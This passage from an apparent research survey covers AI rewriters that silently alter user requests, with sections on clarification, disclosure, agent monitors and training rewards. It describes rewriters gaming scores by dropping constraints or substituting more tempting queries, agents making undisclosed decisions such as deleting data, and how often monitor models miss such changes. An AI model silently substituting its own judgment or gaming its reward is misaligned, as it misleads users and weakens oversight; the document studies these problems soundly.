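*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces REVOIR, a system that estimates the value of each question directly. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each one a weight. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the answers that different users would give, revises the weights, and estimates how good its best response would then be. It subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question, and asks only if the result is higher than the value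 of acting now. The value of acting now includes the chance that the user will correct a mistake, so this is the same comparison as 1 − *k* against 0.94 in the restaurant example.

REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the hidden preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a system that always asked by about six percentage points, probably because of the examples. Without them, it satisfied about 50 percent, almost the same as the system that always asked, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions.

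The team also tested ambiguous questions, using GPT-5.4-mini among other models. When the conversation ended with the answer, methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct answers, in a test with a smaller model, only REVOIR reduced the combined number of questions and corrections. GPT-5.4-mini on its own, instructed to reason before acting, rarely asked questions when set to reason at length. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to one interpretation instead of checking whether that interpretation was right.

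All of these users were simulated, which makes stated guesses look better than they would with real users, who will let some mistakes through. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' main test, the simulated user's job was to correct any answer that missed their intent, which corresponds to the case in which a stated guess is worth 0.94.

### Requirements that nobody would state

A system that asked about everything the user left unsaid would be useless. Someone who says "delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose a report they are still writing, and would be surprised to have to say so.

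*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents can work out such requirements in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, where they couldn't ask questions. In the case of the old documents, the agent had to leave out active projects and files without backups. In another scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods does what the request literally says, but each person would then hear only one channel of a stereo recording. The agent also had to turn on mono audio, centre the left-right balance and make sure the podcast was still playing.

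The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this result doesn't mean that agents get half of ordinary requests wrong. In partial failures, agents often acted without first looking for relevant information, such as a clash in the calendar.

Checking the available information is often the best alternative to asking the user. For example, an agent can check in a fraction of a second whether a file has a backup, without disturbing anyone. The value-of-information rule applies to such checks as much as to questions. A rewriter can likewise reread the conversation, and should then ask only about what is still uncertain and would change the result.

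Even in these scenarios, the agent can't always infer what the user wants. In one, the phone's audio balance was set well to one side before the user asked to share the AirPods, and the agent had to centre it to pass. But a user who hears poorly in one ear might have chosen that setting deliberately. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts check that each scenario reflected shared expectations, but they acknowledge that people of different ages and cultures may expect different things. A reasonable compromise would be to centre the balance and tell the user, who can easily change it back.

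### What questions cost the user

The most obvious drawback of asking a question is the time it takes to answer, which depends on the question's form. *ProCompNav* (2026) timed 20 people as they answered questions from a system that searches for a particular object based on an ambiguous description. Yes-or-no questions took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer and open questions took 9.3 seconds. All 20 preferred yes-or-no questions. In a separate comparison, 14 of 20 preferred getting several questions together instead of one at a time.

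A question that takes a few seconds to answer hardly delays a user who is at the screen. But if the user has given an agent a long job and gone to do something else, the question interrupts them, and the job may stop until they return. An agent that asks five minutes into an overnight task can lose the whole night waiting for an answer. It is therefore usually better to ask before the work starts, or to carry on with the parts that don't depend on the answer.

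Bad questions also irritate users. In Pu and colleagues' study, an LLM judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38 percent of the attempts where it asked anything, and that agents from every developer in the study often packed several questions into one. People who get too many pointless questions may stop reading them carefully, which makes the useful ones less effective too.

Asking the user also has a less obvious drawback, which comes after the question. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether being asked changes how carefully people check the answer. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke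 a requirement that the instructions clearly stated.

In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installable within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves. The faulty reply respected the user's preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
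| All replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood them better and felt less need to double-check, although they didn't trust it more in general. They also accepted more faulty replies. They accepted 60 percent when the fault was close to something the assistant had asked about and 43 percent when it was elsewhere.

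People who were asked questions distinguished correct replies from faulty ones about as well as people who weren't. The gap between the acceptance rates for the two kinds of reply was 24 points with questions and 22 points without them. Questions made people readier to accept both kinds, which is partly a benefit when the reply is correct. But the questions also made the replies fit what people preferred, while those who weren't asked got a random choice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better-fitting reply from the effect of being asked. The decisions were also imaginary, and people with their own money at stake might have checked more carefully.

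Still, a system deciding whether to ask should account for the extra faulty replies that users accept when it does. If one reply in ten breaks a stated condition, a 13-point rise in acceptance means about 1.3 more bad replies accepted per hundred. Better restaurant suggestions are worth that increase, but for deletions or payments it is a serious risk. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems do extra checks on the parts of a reply they asked about, because users are likely to check those parts less. A rewriter that asks "Will you install it yourself?" should therefore check the one-week deadline again after it gets the answer.

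### When a rewriter stands in between

A chatbot that is unsure what the user meant can ask, but a rewriter or an executor may have no way to reach the user. According to OpenAI, the developer version of deep research leaves out the follow-up questions and rewriting that ChatGPT users get, unless developers add them. The same research model can therefore receive requests whether or not anyone has clarified them with the user.

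In teams of agents, often only the top agent can ask the user questions. OpenClaw's *Ask user* describes a tool that lets an agent ask a person up to three questions through a chat app such as Slack or Telegram. The documentation reserves the tool for decisions that belong to the user. The main agent has it, but subagents working in the background don't, so users don't get questions from agents they didn't know existed. A subagent that finds its instructions ambiguous therefore has to guess, unless it can return the question to the agent that sent them.

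The orchestrator should tell each executor when to stop and report uncertainty, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends for every instruction to a subagent. The orchestrator may already have the information to resolve the uncertainty without asking the user. When GPT-5's executor kept finding a novel called *The Calamity Club* instead of a film, it could have reported the mismatch, and the orchestrator could have rechecked the user's list.

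If nobody can answer a question, the system has to compare guessing with covering several readings, leaving the detail open or not acting. For a search, it can cover both readings. For the two folders, a guess was worth −0.80, so the agent should leave both alone and report that it couldn't tell which one to delete.

Questions can also go from the downstream model back to the rewriter. Claude's tool for asking questions sends them to whatever application is running the model. In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers to display the questions to the user and return the user's selections. But in a system with a rewriter, a developer might let the rewriter answer instead. That makes sense if the answer is in the original request or its context. Otherwise, the rewriter's reply is another guess, and a worse one than usual because the downstream model will treat it as the user's own decision.

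The rewriter also shouldn't forward every question to the user, because the downstream model's questions are about *q′*, which the user may never have seen. Suppose an executor had sent GPT-5's orchestrator the question, "Which recording of 'The Night We Met' do you mean?" A user who wanted the date of a novel would be baffled, and might pick a recording just to move on. Before forwarding a question, the rewriter should check whether it concerns something the user said or something the rewriter added. If the rewriter added it, the rewriter should withdraw the addition.

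Several executors may have questions at once, so a user who gave one instruction could be interrupted five times. The orchestrator can remove duplicates, answer what it can from the context, and ask the user the remaining questions together, which most participants in the *ProCompNav* study preferred. It should record which executor each question came from so that the answer reaches the right one. Claude Code already does something similar with permission requests. According to Anthropic, when a background subagent needs approval for an action, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name, and the user can refuse that action without stopping the rest of the subagent's work.

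## What should the user and the downstream model be told about the rewrite?

When a rewriter chooses a meaning without asking, the user can correct that choice only if they know about it. The downstream model sometimes has to give up one condition to meet another, so it may also need to know what the rewriter chose.

Suppose a user types, "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference, under €150 a night." Their calendar lists a conference at a congress center from 12 to 14 May, and last year they booked a hotel with a gym. The rewriter can pass this information to the downstream model in three ways.

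It can send the rewrite alone:

> I need a hotel near the congress center in Lisbon from 12 to 14 May, with a gym, for under €150 a night.

It can send the rewrite beside the original:

> Original: Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference, under €150 a night.
>
> Rewrite: I need a hotel near the congress center in Lisbon from 12 to 14 May, with a gym, for under €150 a night.

Or it can send a structured request that gives the status of each condition:

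| Condition | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Lisbon | stated | request |
| Price | under €150 a night | stated | request |
| Dates | 12 to 14 May | inferred | calendar |
| Area | near the congress center | inferred | calendar |
| Gym | yes | inferred | last year's booking |
| Breakfast | any | left open | none |

With only the rewrite, the downstream model can check whether any hotel meets all the conditions, but not whether the user set them. The price limit came from the user, and the rewriter guessed the gym from an old booking, but the rewrite doesn't show this. If every nearby hotel with a gym costs at least €170, the model may well recommend one at that price, breaking the user's price limit to keep the gym.

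A model given both the original and the rewrite can tell that the user mentioned a price but not a gym. It could also detect if the rewriter had dropped the price. But it can't tell that the dates have better support than the gym, because the user typed neither and the model doesn't have the calendar.

The structured request shows that difference, so the model can give up the gym first and report that it did. The "left open" row also helps by marking the breakfast preference as one the model shouldn't choose for the user. However, the labels are only as accurate as the rewriter's reading of the request. When GPT-5 sent its executor to look for a song instead of a novel, it might have labeled "song" as stated. The structured request also has no row for any condition the rewriter dropped.

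A developer can catch some wrong labels by requiring the rewriter to copy the user's exact words next to each stated condition. Ordinary software can then confirm that those words appear in the request. "Song" would fail, because the user never typed it. The check can't show that the rewriter interpreted those words correctly, and it won't find dropped conditions, so it's better to send the original request along with the table where possible.

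Sometimes the system can't send the original request along with the rewrite. A privacy rewriter is meant to keep the original from the remote model, and many search engines accept only a query. In these cases, the system can keep the table and use it to check the results.

This comparison is based on what each form contains, not on an experiment that tested all three. The closest evidence comes from the tests of weakened handoffs between agents, where explicitly labeling an action as one that must stop eliminated forbidden actions. Models can evidently make good use of a label that gives a condition's status.

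### Writing in the user's voice

The mediator that Liu and colleagues built for chatbots sends only the rewrite. They prompt it to write a first-person request, without commentary, "exactly as if it came directly from the User". They call the mediator a "transparent" layer, apparently in the engineering sense that nobody notices it.

One rule their refiner produced shows what this can hide. Under this rule, the mediator should replace ambiguous terms with precise ones, such as "go up based on" with "proportional". Suppose a user says the price of a party goes up based on the number of guests. The price might be proportional to that number, or a fixed fee plus a charge for each guest. "Proportional" rules out the fixed fee, and the assistant receives the word as the user's own description.

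Liu and colleagues argue that users expect an immediate provisional answer more than repeated requests for clarification, which gives them a reason to keep the process out of sight. Leaving out the old conversation also protects the assistant from its own earlier wrong guesses. But the mediator could leave out those guesses and still attach the user's messages, or mark "proportional" as its own interpretation, without asking the user anything.

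### What products show

Search engines solved the disclosure problem for spelling long ago. Google shows results for the corrected query, says so above them, and links to a search for what the user typed, so the user can undo the correction with one click. The notice takes up a line or two and appears only when the engine has changed the query.

A single link works less well for a longer rewrite. The Lisbon user would want to drop the gym but keep the dates. Shopping sites deal with this by showing each active filter as a tag that the shopper can remove, and a developer with a structured request could do the same for each inferred condition.

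AI products mostly offer less than this. Google Cloud's console is probably the best of the arrangements described earlier because it lets users edit the image prompt, while OpenAI shows its revised image prompt only with the finished picture. OpenAI's deep research models also return a list of the searches they ran, which is useful to an engineer looking for a fault, but a user might have to read dozens of queries to notice that many of them include "gym".

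Google Cloud also lets developers switch off the rewriter for its Imagen model. This suits people who write careful prompts and want the model to follow them. It doesn't help people who don't know their prompts are being rewritten, and switching the rewriter off removes useful additions along with unwanted ones.

OpenAI's guidance for deep research comes closest to marking conditions. The follow-up questions in ChatGPT let the user settle the most important choices first, and the rule to treat unstated details as open-ended serves the same purpose as the "left open" row of the table.

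The sample instructions have no equivalent of the "inferred" label, though, so the research model isn't told that the preference for official websites came from OpenAI's template. A developer could fix this by having the rewriter list its additions under a separate heading.

### What developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

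The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to rewriting. OpenAI warns there that a purely literal model fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, which is where they most need its abilities. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have made.

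OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email, but the principle also applies to rewriters. The Lisbon user decided on the price limit, but the gym is a prediction about what they want. If a rewriter states both in the user's voice, it presents the prediction as the user's decision.

By Mowshowitz's account, a model following the Spec should also cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and should not get around a restriction by delegating the work. The guidance on context is less favorable to disclosure. The model should use context silently or naturally where possible, without letting it override the details of a request or exposing private information. For the vegan user in San Francisco, using context naturally is much better than using it silently, because an answer that begins "Here are some vegan restaurants" shows the chosen reading without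 a separate notice.

Anthropic takes a similar position. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must be open about not helping. Under this rule, a rewriter that turned a request for an explicit story into a request for a tamer one would have to disclose the change.

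A system with a rewriter can follow such rules at one step and still mislead the user. A downstream model that does everything in *q′* has no shortfall to report. The rewriter made the change, but its output goes to that model rather than to the user. The rewriter, or software that holds both versions, therefore has to disclose the change. Many rewriters are also small models from other developers, such as the one in Kotte's experiment, and neither document governs those.

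Writing as the user also creates a problem under the Model Spec, which ranks instructions partly by who gave them. Mowshowitz reports that users can now override the rule on controlling and communicating side effects. If a rewriter adds "don't bother me with minor changes" in the user's voice, the downstream model may take that as the user's permission to report less.

Both documents state aims that models don't always meet. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec, but it was published seven months before the revision.

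### Can another model find the changes?

If a system doesn't report its own changes, a separate model, called a monitor, could look for them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests monitors on software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor can find important behavior in code that the task document leaves unspecified. The researchers took detailed task documents that came with working code, deleted four or five conditions from most of them, and left the code unchanged. Because the code still follows the full document, the monitor has to look for choices that the reader of the shortened document never made, rather than for bugs. In one illustration, the missing condition is how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that can reverse the models' ranking.

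SilentSwap tests silent substitutions by leaving the document complete and changing five behaviors in each project's code. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. The project's existing tests had to pass after every change, and a new test written for the changed behavior had to pass before the change and fail after it. These requirements rule out changes that have no effect and changes that ordinary testing would catch.

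FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor receives the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm. In one illustration, an agent cleaning up a session risks deleting data the user wanted to keep.

For these sessions, Sun and colleagues distinguish two levels of disclosure. An agent must disclose a decision if it breaks an explicit constraint, changes what the task means or what evidence counts, risks substantial rework, or would probably change the user's choice. A decision is worth disclosing if it is easier to reverse but still affects things like scope, quality or cost. In the Lisbon case, exceeding €150 clearly belongs in the first group. The gym would probably belong in the second, unless requiring one ruled out most of the hotels.

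Eight models served as monitors. They were given either the raw material or a graph that grouped related pieces of code or session steps and linked each to its source. In the main test, every example contained something to find, and the monitor had to say what it was. The best score for describing the right decision in real sessions was 0.52 out of 1, from GLM-5.3 with the graph. The best score for finding omitted requirements, which included a penalty for false findings, was 0.56, from Kimi K3 with the graph. Silent substitutions were easier to locate, with a best score of 0.71, but the monitors were told that each project contained exactly five.

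In another test, some examples had nothing to disclose, and three of the models had to answer only yes or no. The table gives their results with the graph. The first figure in each pair is the share of examples needing disclosure that the monitor flagged, and the second is the share of the other examples that it flagged by mistake.

| Monitor | Omitted requirements | Silent substitutions | Real sessions |
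|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

The graph raised detection by 2 to 12 percentage points in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. Each figure comes from only 50 examples, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off or set to low, and might do better with more reasoning.

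Monitors did worse on longer sessions. Without the graph, three monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67 percent of the shortest third of real sessions, but only 42 percent of the longest third. These sessions also leave out the changes users find hardest to catch, because the researchers selected sessions in which someone had objected.

The monitors in SilentSwap had the original document, which a monitor in a system with a rewriter may lack. If a rewriter had altered the requirements before the coding agent saw them, the code would match the altered version, and nothing would look wrong to a monitor that had only that version. A monitor therefore needs the user's own words, even if the downstream model doesn't get them.

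### How much should the user have to read?

False alarms make disclosure less useful. Suppose one session in ten contains a decision that the user should hear about, and the monitors perform as they did on real sessions. In 1,000 sessions, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 54 of the 100 that warrant an alert and wrongly flag 144 of the other 900, so about 27 percent of its alerts would be justified. Luna would correctly flag 94 but raise 756 false alarms, so only 11 percent of its alerts would be justified. Users would learn almost nothing from Luna's alerts, since 10 percent of all sessions warrant one anyway.

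A rewriter that reports its own additions doesn't have to search for them, but it can still report too many. Even the short Lisbon request produced three inferred conditions, and a research prompt might contain thirty. Most users would skip a list that long and could miss the one item they'd object to.

There is little direct evidence on how often people notice and correct a stated assumption. The closest is Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which even people who hadn't answered any questions first often accepted replies that broke a stated requirement. People may miss a stated assumption at least as often, because it needn't contradict anything they said. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the value of stating an assumption depends heavily on how often people notice and correct it. Stating one might also reassure people, so that they check the rest of the answer less. The assistant's questions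 seemed to have that effect in the experiment, but it didn't test stated assumptions.

It therefore makes sense to choose what to show the user based on its consequences. Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, the plan called for the best classifier setting but didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds) mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy before asking the user. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.80, but recall fell from 1.00 to 0.33. With the review, Codex asked first, and the user also chose accuracy. The choice was still worth raising, because someone screening for a disease might have preferred recall.

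The two levels in AgentMonBench suggest where each kind of notice should go. If an action is hard to undo, the system should show a must-disclose decision before it acts. Otherwise, it should show the decision next to the result. Lesser choices can go in a list that the user can open, and the full rewrite can go in a log for anyone investigating a complaint.

For the Lisbon search, the answer could begin, "These hotels are near the congress center and free from 12 to 14 May." The user would then see the dates and area in a sentence they would read anyway. If requiring a gym had excluded most of the cheaper hotels, a second sentence could say so, with a link to include them.

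## Which training signals discourage silent changes to a request?

A rewriter's training partly determines whether it adds a gym to someone's hotel search and whether it reports the addition. Many training methods score several of the rewriter's versions of a request and make the high-scoring kinds more common. The rewriter learns to do whatever raises its score, so its behavior depends heavily on what the developers choose to score.

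Scoring a rewriter only on the downstream result encourages it to change what the user asked for. For example, a user might ask for "good restaurants near me, open after ten". If the score measures how well the results answer the rewritten query, the rewriter can score higher by dropping the opening hours, because almost any good restaurant nearby satisfies the shorter query. If the score counts clicks or viewing time, the rewriter can score higher by asking for something more tempting than what the user typed. Neither score depends on whether the user learns about the change, so the training doesn't reward the rewriter for disclosing it.

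### Three training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model inputs paired with the outputs they want, and adjust it to make those outputs more likely. The model imitates its examples, including any bad ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one better than the other. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, so developers only need to know which output is better and don't have to supply a perfect example.

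Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the model write a group of outputs for each input. A scoring rule gives each output *i* a reward *Rᵢ*, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

GRPO training makes outputs with a positive advantage, *Aᵢ*, more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. If every output in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Because the advantage is relative to the group, GRPO can encourage a bad rewrite when the others are worse.

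### Learning from what users typed next

People often correct their own searches. Someone types a query, clicks on nothing, then types a second query and watches one of the results for more than ten seconds. Ren and colleagues collected such pairs of queries from four weeks of WeChat searches and used the second query as the target for rewriting the first. Like other corrections, a second query is better evidence of intent than a click.

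Many pairs of queries were unusable because the person had changed the subject. Simple rules removed about half of them. Panels of three language models then voted on whether the second query kept the subject, task and constraints of the first while adding something useful, and on whether the context supported the added detail. About a third of the remaining pairs passed both votes.

Some pairs that failed the vote on context became training examples that teach the rewriter to leave a query unchanged when the context doesn't settle its meaning. For example, suppose someone searches for "crepe cake" and then for "crepe cake Shanghai", with nothing in their history about Shanghai. They did want Shanghai, but a rewriter could only have guessed that.

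The rewriter, WeFair, went through three stages. During supervised fine-tuning, it first learned to predict people's queries from their earlier activity, using about 1.5 million examples. It then learned to produce the right rewrite or pass-through marker, at first with an explanation and later without one.

The second stage, DPO, added engagement data. The better output in each pair was the user's own second query or a rewrite whose first ten results included a video the user later watched. The worse output was a rewrite with no such video in its first hundred results. For queries that should stay unchanged, the better output was the pass-through marker and the worse was a rewrite.

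In the last stage, GRPO, the rewriter wrote 32 outputs for each query and earned

- 2 points for exactly matching the user's second query,
- 0.5 points for passing through a query that should stay unchanged,
- 0 points for anything else.

A correct pass-through earns less than a matching rewrite because it is much easier. A pass-through always uses the same marker, whereas the 2-billion-parameter version of WeFair matched the user's exact words for only 26 percent of the queries that needed a rewrite. Suppose a rewrite matches a quarter of the time when the query needs one. If both kinds of success earned 1 point, the rewriter would do best to pass a query through unless it was more than 80 percent sure that the query needed changing, and it could collect most of its reward by leaving queries unchanged. With 2 points for a matching rewrite and 0.5 for a correct pass-through, the threshold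 falls to 50 percent.

The table shows what each stage contributed when the total amount of training data was held equal. Overall accuracy is the share of test queries that the rewriter either changed in line with the user's need or correctly left alone.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Unchanged queries correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.5% | 25.5% |
| With DPO | 56.5% | 22.8% |
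| With GRPO | 70.4% | 55.4% |
| All three stages | 72.8% | 53.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the exact-match reward. The engagement signal alone barely helped, and it made the rewriter slightly more likely to change queries it should have left unchanged.

WeFair also drifted much less than WeWrite, an earlier WeChat rewriter of the same size that Ren and colleagues retrained on the same data. The rate of intent drift, in their narrower sense of a rewrite that the context supports but the user didn't want, was 16.45 percent for WeWrite and 5.36 percent for WeFair. The rate of unsupported additions was 6.4 percent for WeWrite and 2.4 percent for WeFair. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model with no special training, drifted even less, at 4.2 percent, but it found a suitable rewrite for 70 percent of the queries that needed one, compared with WeFair's 84 percent.

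These error rates cover only the queries that needed a rewrite. WeFair also changed 47 percent of the queries that didn't need one, and WeWrite changed 90 percent. These unnecessary rewrites may have been harmless, but the drift figures don't count any that were harmful.

### Why a more generous reward did worse

Exact matching seems too harsh, because a rewriter that produces "videos of people eating crepe cake" gets no reward if the user typed "crepe cake eating videos". Ren and colleagues therefore tried adding up to 0.5 points for other signs of quality: characters shared with the user's second query, results that included a video the user later watched, or approval from a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). A stricter version of the last test required four approvals out of four.

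All the rewriters in this comparison skipped DPO.

| Reward in the GRPO stage | Overall accuracy | Encouraged outputs that were right | Discouraged outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 70.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| With similarity | 46.6% | 83.0% | 61.6% |
| With engagement | 46.1% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| With reward model | 48.6% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| With reward model, four votes | 50.8% | 64.5% | 76.3% |

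Every addition left the rewriter less accurate than supervised fine-tuning alone, which reached 55.5 percent. This was probably in part because near misses now earned points, which raised the expected reward for changing a query when it was unclear whether it needed a change. The share of queries the rewriter correctly left alone fell from 55 percent to between 14 and 17 percent. A larger reward for leaving queries unchanged might have restored the balance, but the rewriter also found suitable rewrites for fewer of the queries that needed one, down from 79 percent to between 63 and 70 percent.

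The last two columns measure purity, the paper's term for how often the reward pushes the model in the right direction. An LLM judge checked the outputs for 500 queries. With engagement in the reward, about 30 percent of the outputs that training encouraged were wrong. With exact matching, none were, but that result is nearly guaranteed because the judge uses the same second query to decide what is right.

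Exact matching, by contrast, discourages some correct outputs. Of the outputs it discouraged, 28.5 percent were right, and many of these were presumably valid paraphrases. Ren and colleagues argue that this does limited damage. When no output in a group earns a reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A paraphrase is therefore discouraged only when another output in its group has earned a reward, which gives training a correct output to move toward. Purity is also an imperfect predictor of accuracy, since requiring four votes lowered overall purity but raised accuracy by about two points.

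In a ten-day live test, WeFair replaced WeWrite for some users. Their click rate rose by 2.95 percent, their rate of watching a video for more than ten seconds rose by 2.59 percent, and they retyped queries 2.35 percent less often. Part of this came from an extra search channel that used the new rewrites; without it, the changes were 1.95, 2.28 and 1.63 percent. Clicks and views would also rise if the rewrites had simply become more tempting, so the fall in retyping is the best sign that people were finding what they wanted.

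As another safeguard, the live system uses only the original query for ranking if the rewriter gives the pass-through marker a probability above 6 percent.

All of this discourages intent drift, but it doesn't encourage WeChat to tell the user when it has searched for something else. An exact match earns 2 points with or without that disclosure.

### Scoring the picture against the user's own words

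Exact matching suits search queries because they are short. WeFair's outputs, for example, average fewer than eight tokens. A prompt for an image generator can run to a hundred words, and two people are unlikely to write the same one, so developers usually score the picture instead of the prompt.

The comparison should use the user's original prompt. If it uses the rewritten one, a rewriter can get a high score by replacing the cat hugging an otter with a single otter, which is easier to draw.

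*PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trains a rewriter using a reward model that checks pictures against the user's original prompt. The model uses 24 criteria, such as whether the picture has the right number of objects, leaves out what the user excluded, and gives each color to the right person. The rewriter wrote eight prompts for each request, a frozen image generator drew a picture from each, and GRPO trained the rewriter to favor the prompts with the highest-scoring pictures. Average accuracy across the criteria rose by 5.1 percentage points. Counting improved by 15 points, while text placement and interactions without physical contact each got worse by less than one point.

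This reward resembles recall without precision because it measures whether the picture contains what the user asked for, but mostly doesn't penalize additions the user didn't rule out. The reward model was also trained on rewritten prompts paired with pictures, so it may be less accurate on the short prompts people type.

A cruder safeguard is to set the reward to zero when the picture is too far from the prompt. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, measured this distance with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable vectors. If *r′* is the picture drawn from the rewritten prompt, the reward is

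*R* = exp(Δ) × CLIP(*q*, *r′*) if CLIP(*q*, *r′*) > 0.2, and otherwise 0

Here Δ is the gain in attractiveness over a picture drawn from the user's own prompt, as scored by another model from 1 to 10.

The threshold prevents a beautiful picture of the wrong subject from receiving any reward, but it allows similarity to fall well below 0.27, the average for pictures from unchanged prompts. A picture at 0.21 would still pass, and if it scored half a point higher for attractiveness, its reward would be 28 percent higher than that of the picture the user would otherwise have got. After training with GRPO, with or without the paper's new method, the rewriters' average similarities were between 0.21 and 0.26.

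The new method encourages variety by dividing each picture's reward by a measure of how many similar pictures are in the same group. Without this step, GRPO rewrote "A snowman standing in the yard" almost identically each time and kept producing night scenes. This is narrowing on a large scale, because everyone who asks for a snowman gets a night scene they never mentioned. The new method produced a wider range of settings. But when the reward treated all pictures above the threshold as equally good, the push for variety used up most of the leeway the threshold allowed, and similarity fell to between 0.21 and 0.23, while ordinary GRPO stayed at 0.26.

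Tang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to stop attractiveness from making up for a loss of meaning. One model both writes the prompts and judges the pictures, with a weight of 0.5 on meaning and 0.25 each on looks and on what people would probably prefer. Part of the reward is a weighted combination of all three scores. The rest depends only on the largest weighted shortfall:

*R*(worst) = 1 − max[*wⱼ* (1 − *sⱼ*)] / max(*wⱼ*)

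where *sⱼ* is the score on each measure and *wⱼ* its weight. A picture that scores 0.6 for meaning and 0.9 for the other two has a weighted average of 0.75, the same as a picture that scores 0.75 on everything. The formula gives the first picture 0.60 and the second 0.75, so good looks no longer hide the problem.

On a test that uses questions to check whether a picture matches the original prompt, the score rose from 76.1 with unchanged prompts to 91.4 with this training. It was 88.1 when the reward was a plain weighted average. Most of the gain didn't depend on the training, since the same base model scored 87.5 when it rewrote prompts without it.

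The judge can also cause additions. Its feedback on a picture drawn from "A fantasy castle in the forest" described a strong match but criticized the lack of "glowing windows or enchanted details". The new prompt added glowing windows, vines, mist and sparkling fireflies. Windows of some kind are implied by the word "castle", but nothing in the request implies fireflies. A judge that treats its own standard for a good castle as part of the request will reward a rewriter for adding details that meet that standard.

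### Which phrase deserves the credit?

A prompt gets one reward, even if nine of its phrases helped and the tenth moved the scarf to the wrong animal. Ordinary GRPO applies the same advantage to every token. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, instead have the rewriter mark where each phrase begins and ends, and give all the tokens in a phrase the same weight. For phrase *s*, the weight before a final rescaling is

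*vₛ* = exp(*β* *bₛ*), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

where *bₛ* is the average change in the log-probability of the phrase's tokens since the last update and *β* sets how strongly the weight responds.

This clearly improved the pictures. On a test of object counts, colors and positions, the overall score rose from 0.91 with ordinary GRPO to 0.95 for one image generator, and from about 0.75 to 0.84 for two others. But the weights depend on how the model is changing, and the method never scores phrases separately for faithfulness, so it can't single out the phrase that moved the scarf. That would require a judge that compares each phrase with *q* and *c*.

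Jiao and colleagues also keep the user's original prompt in each group as a reference. If the original scores below a set level, each rewrite's advantage is its reward minus the original's, so training discourages rewrites that score worse than the original. If the original scores above that level, the method compares the rewrites only with each other. Training can then encourage the best of several rewrites even when the original beat them all and should have been passed through unchanged.

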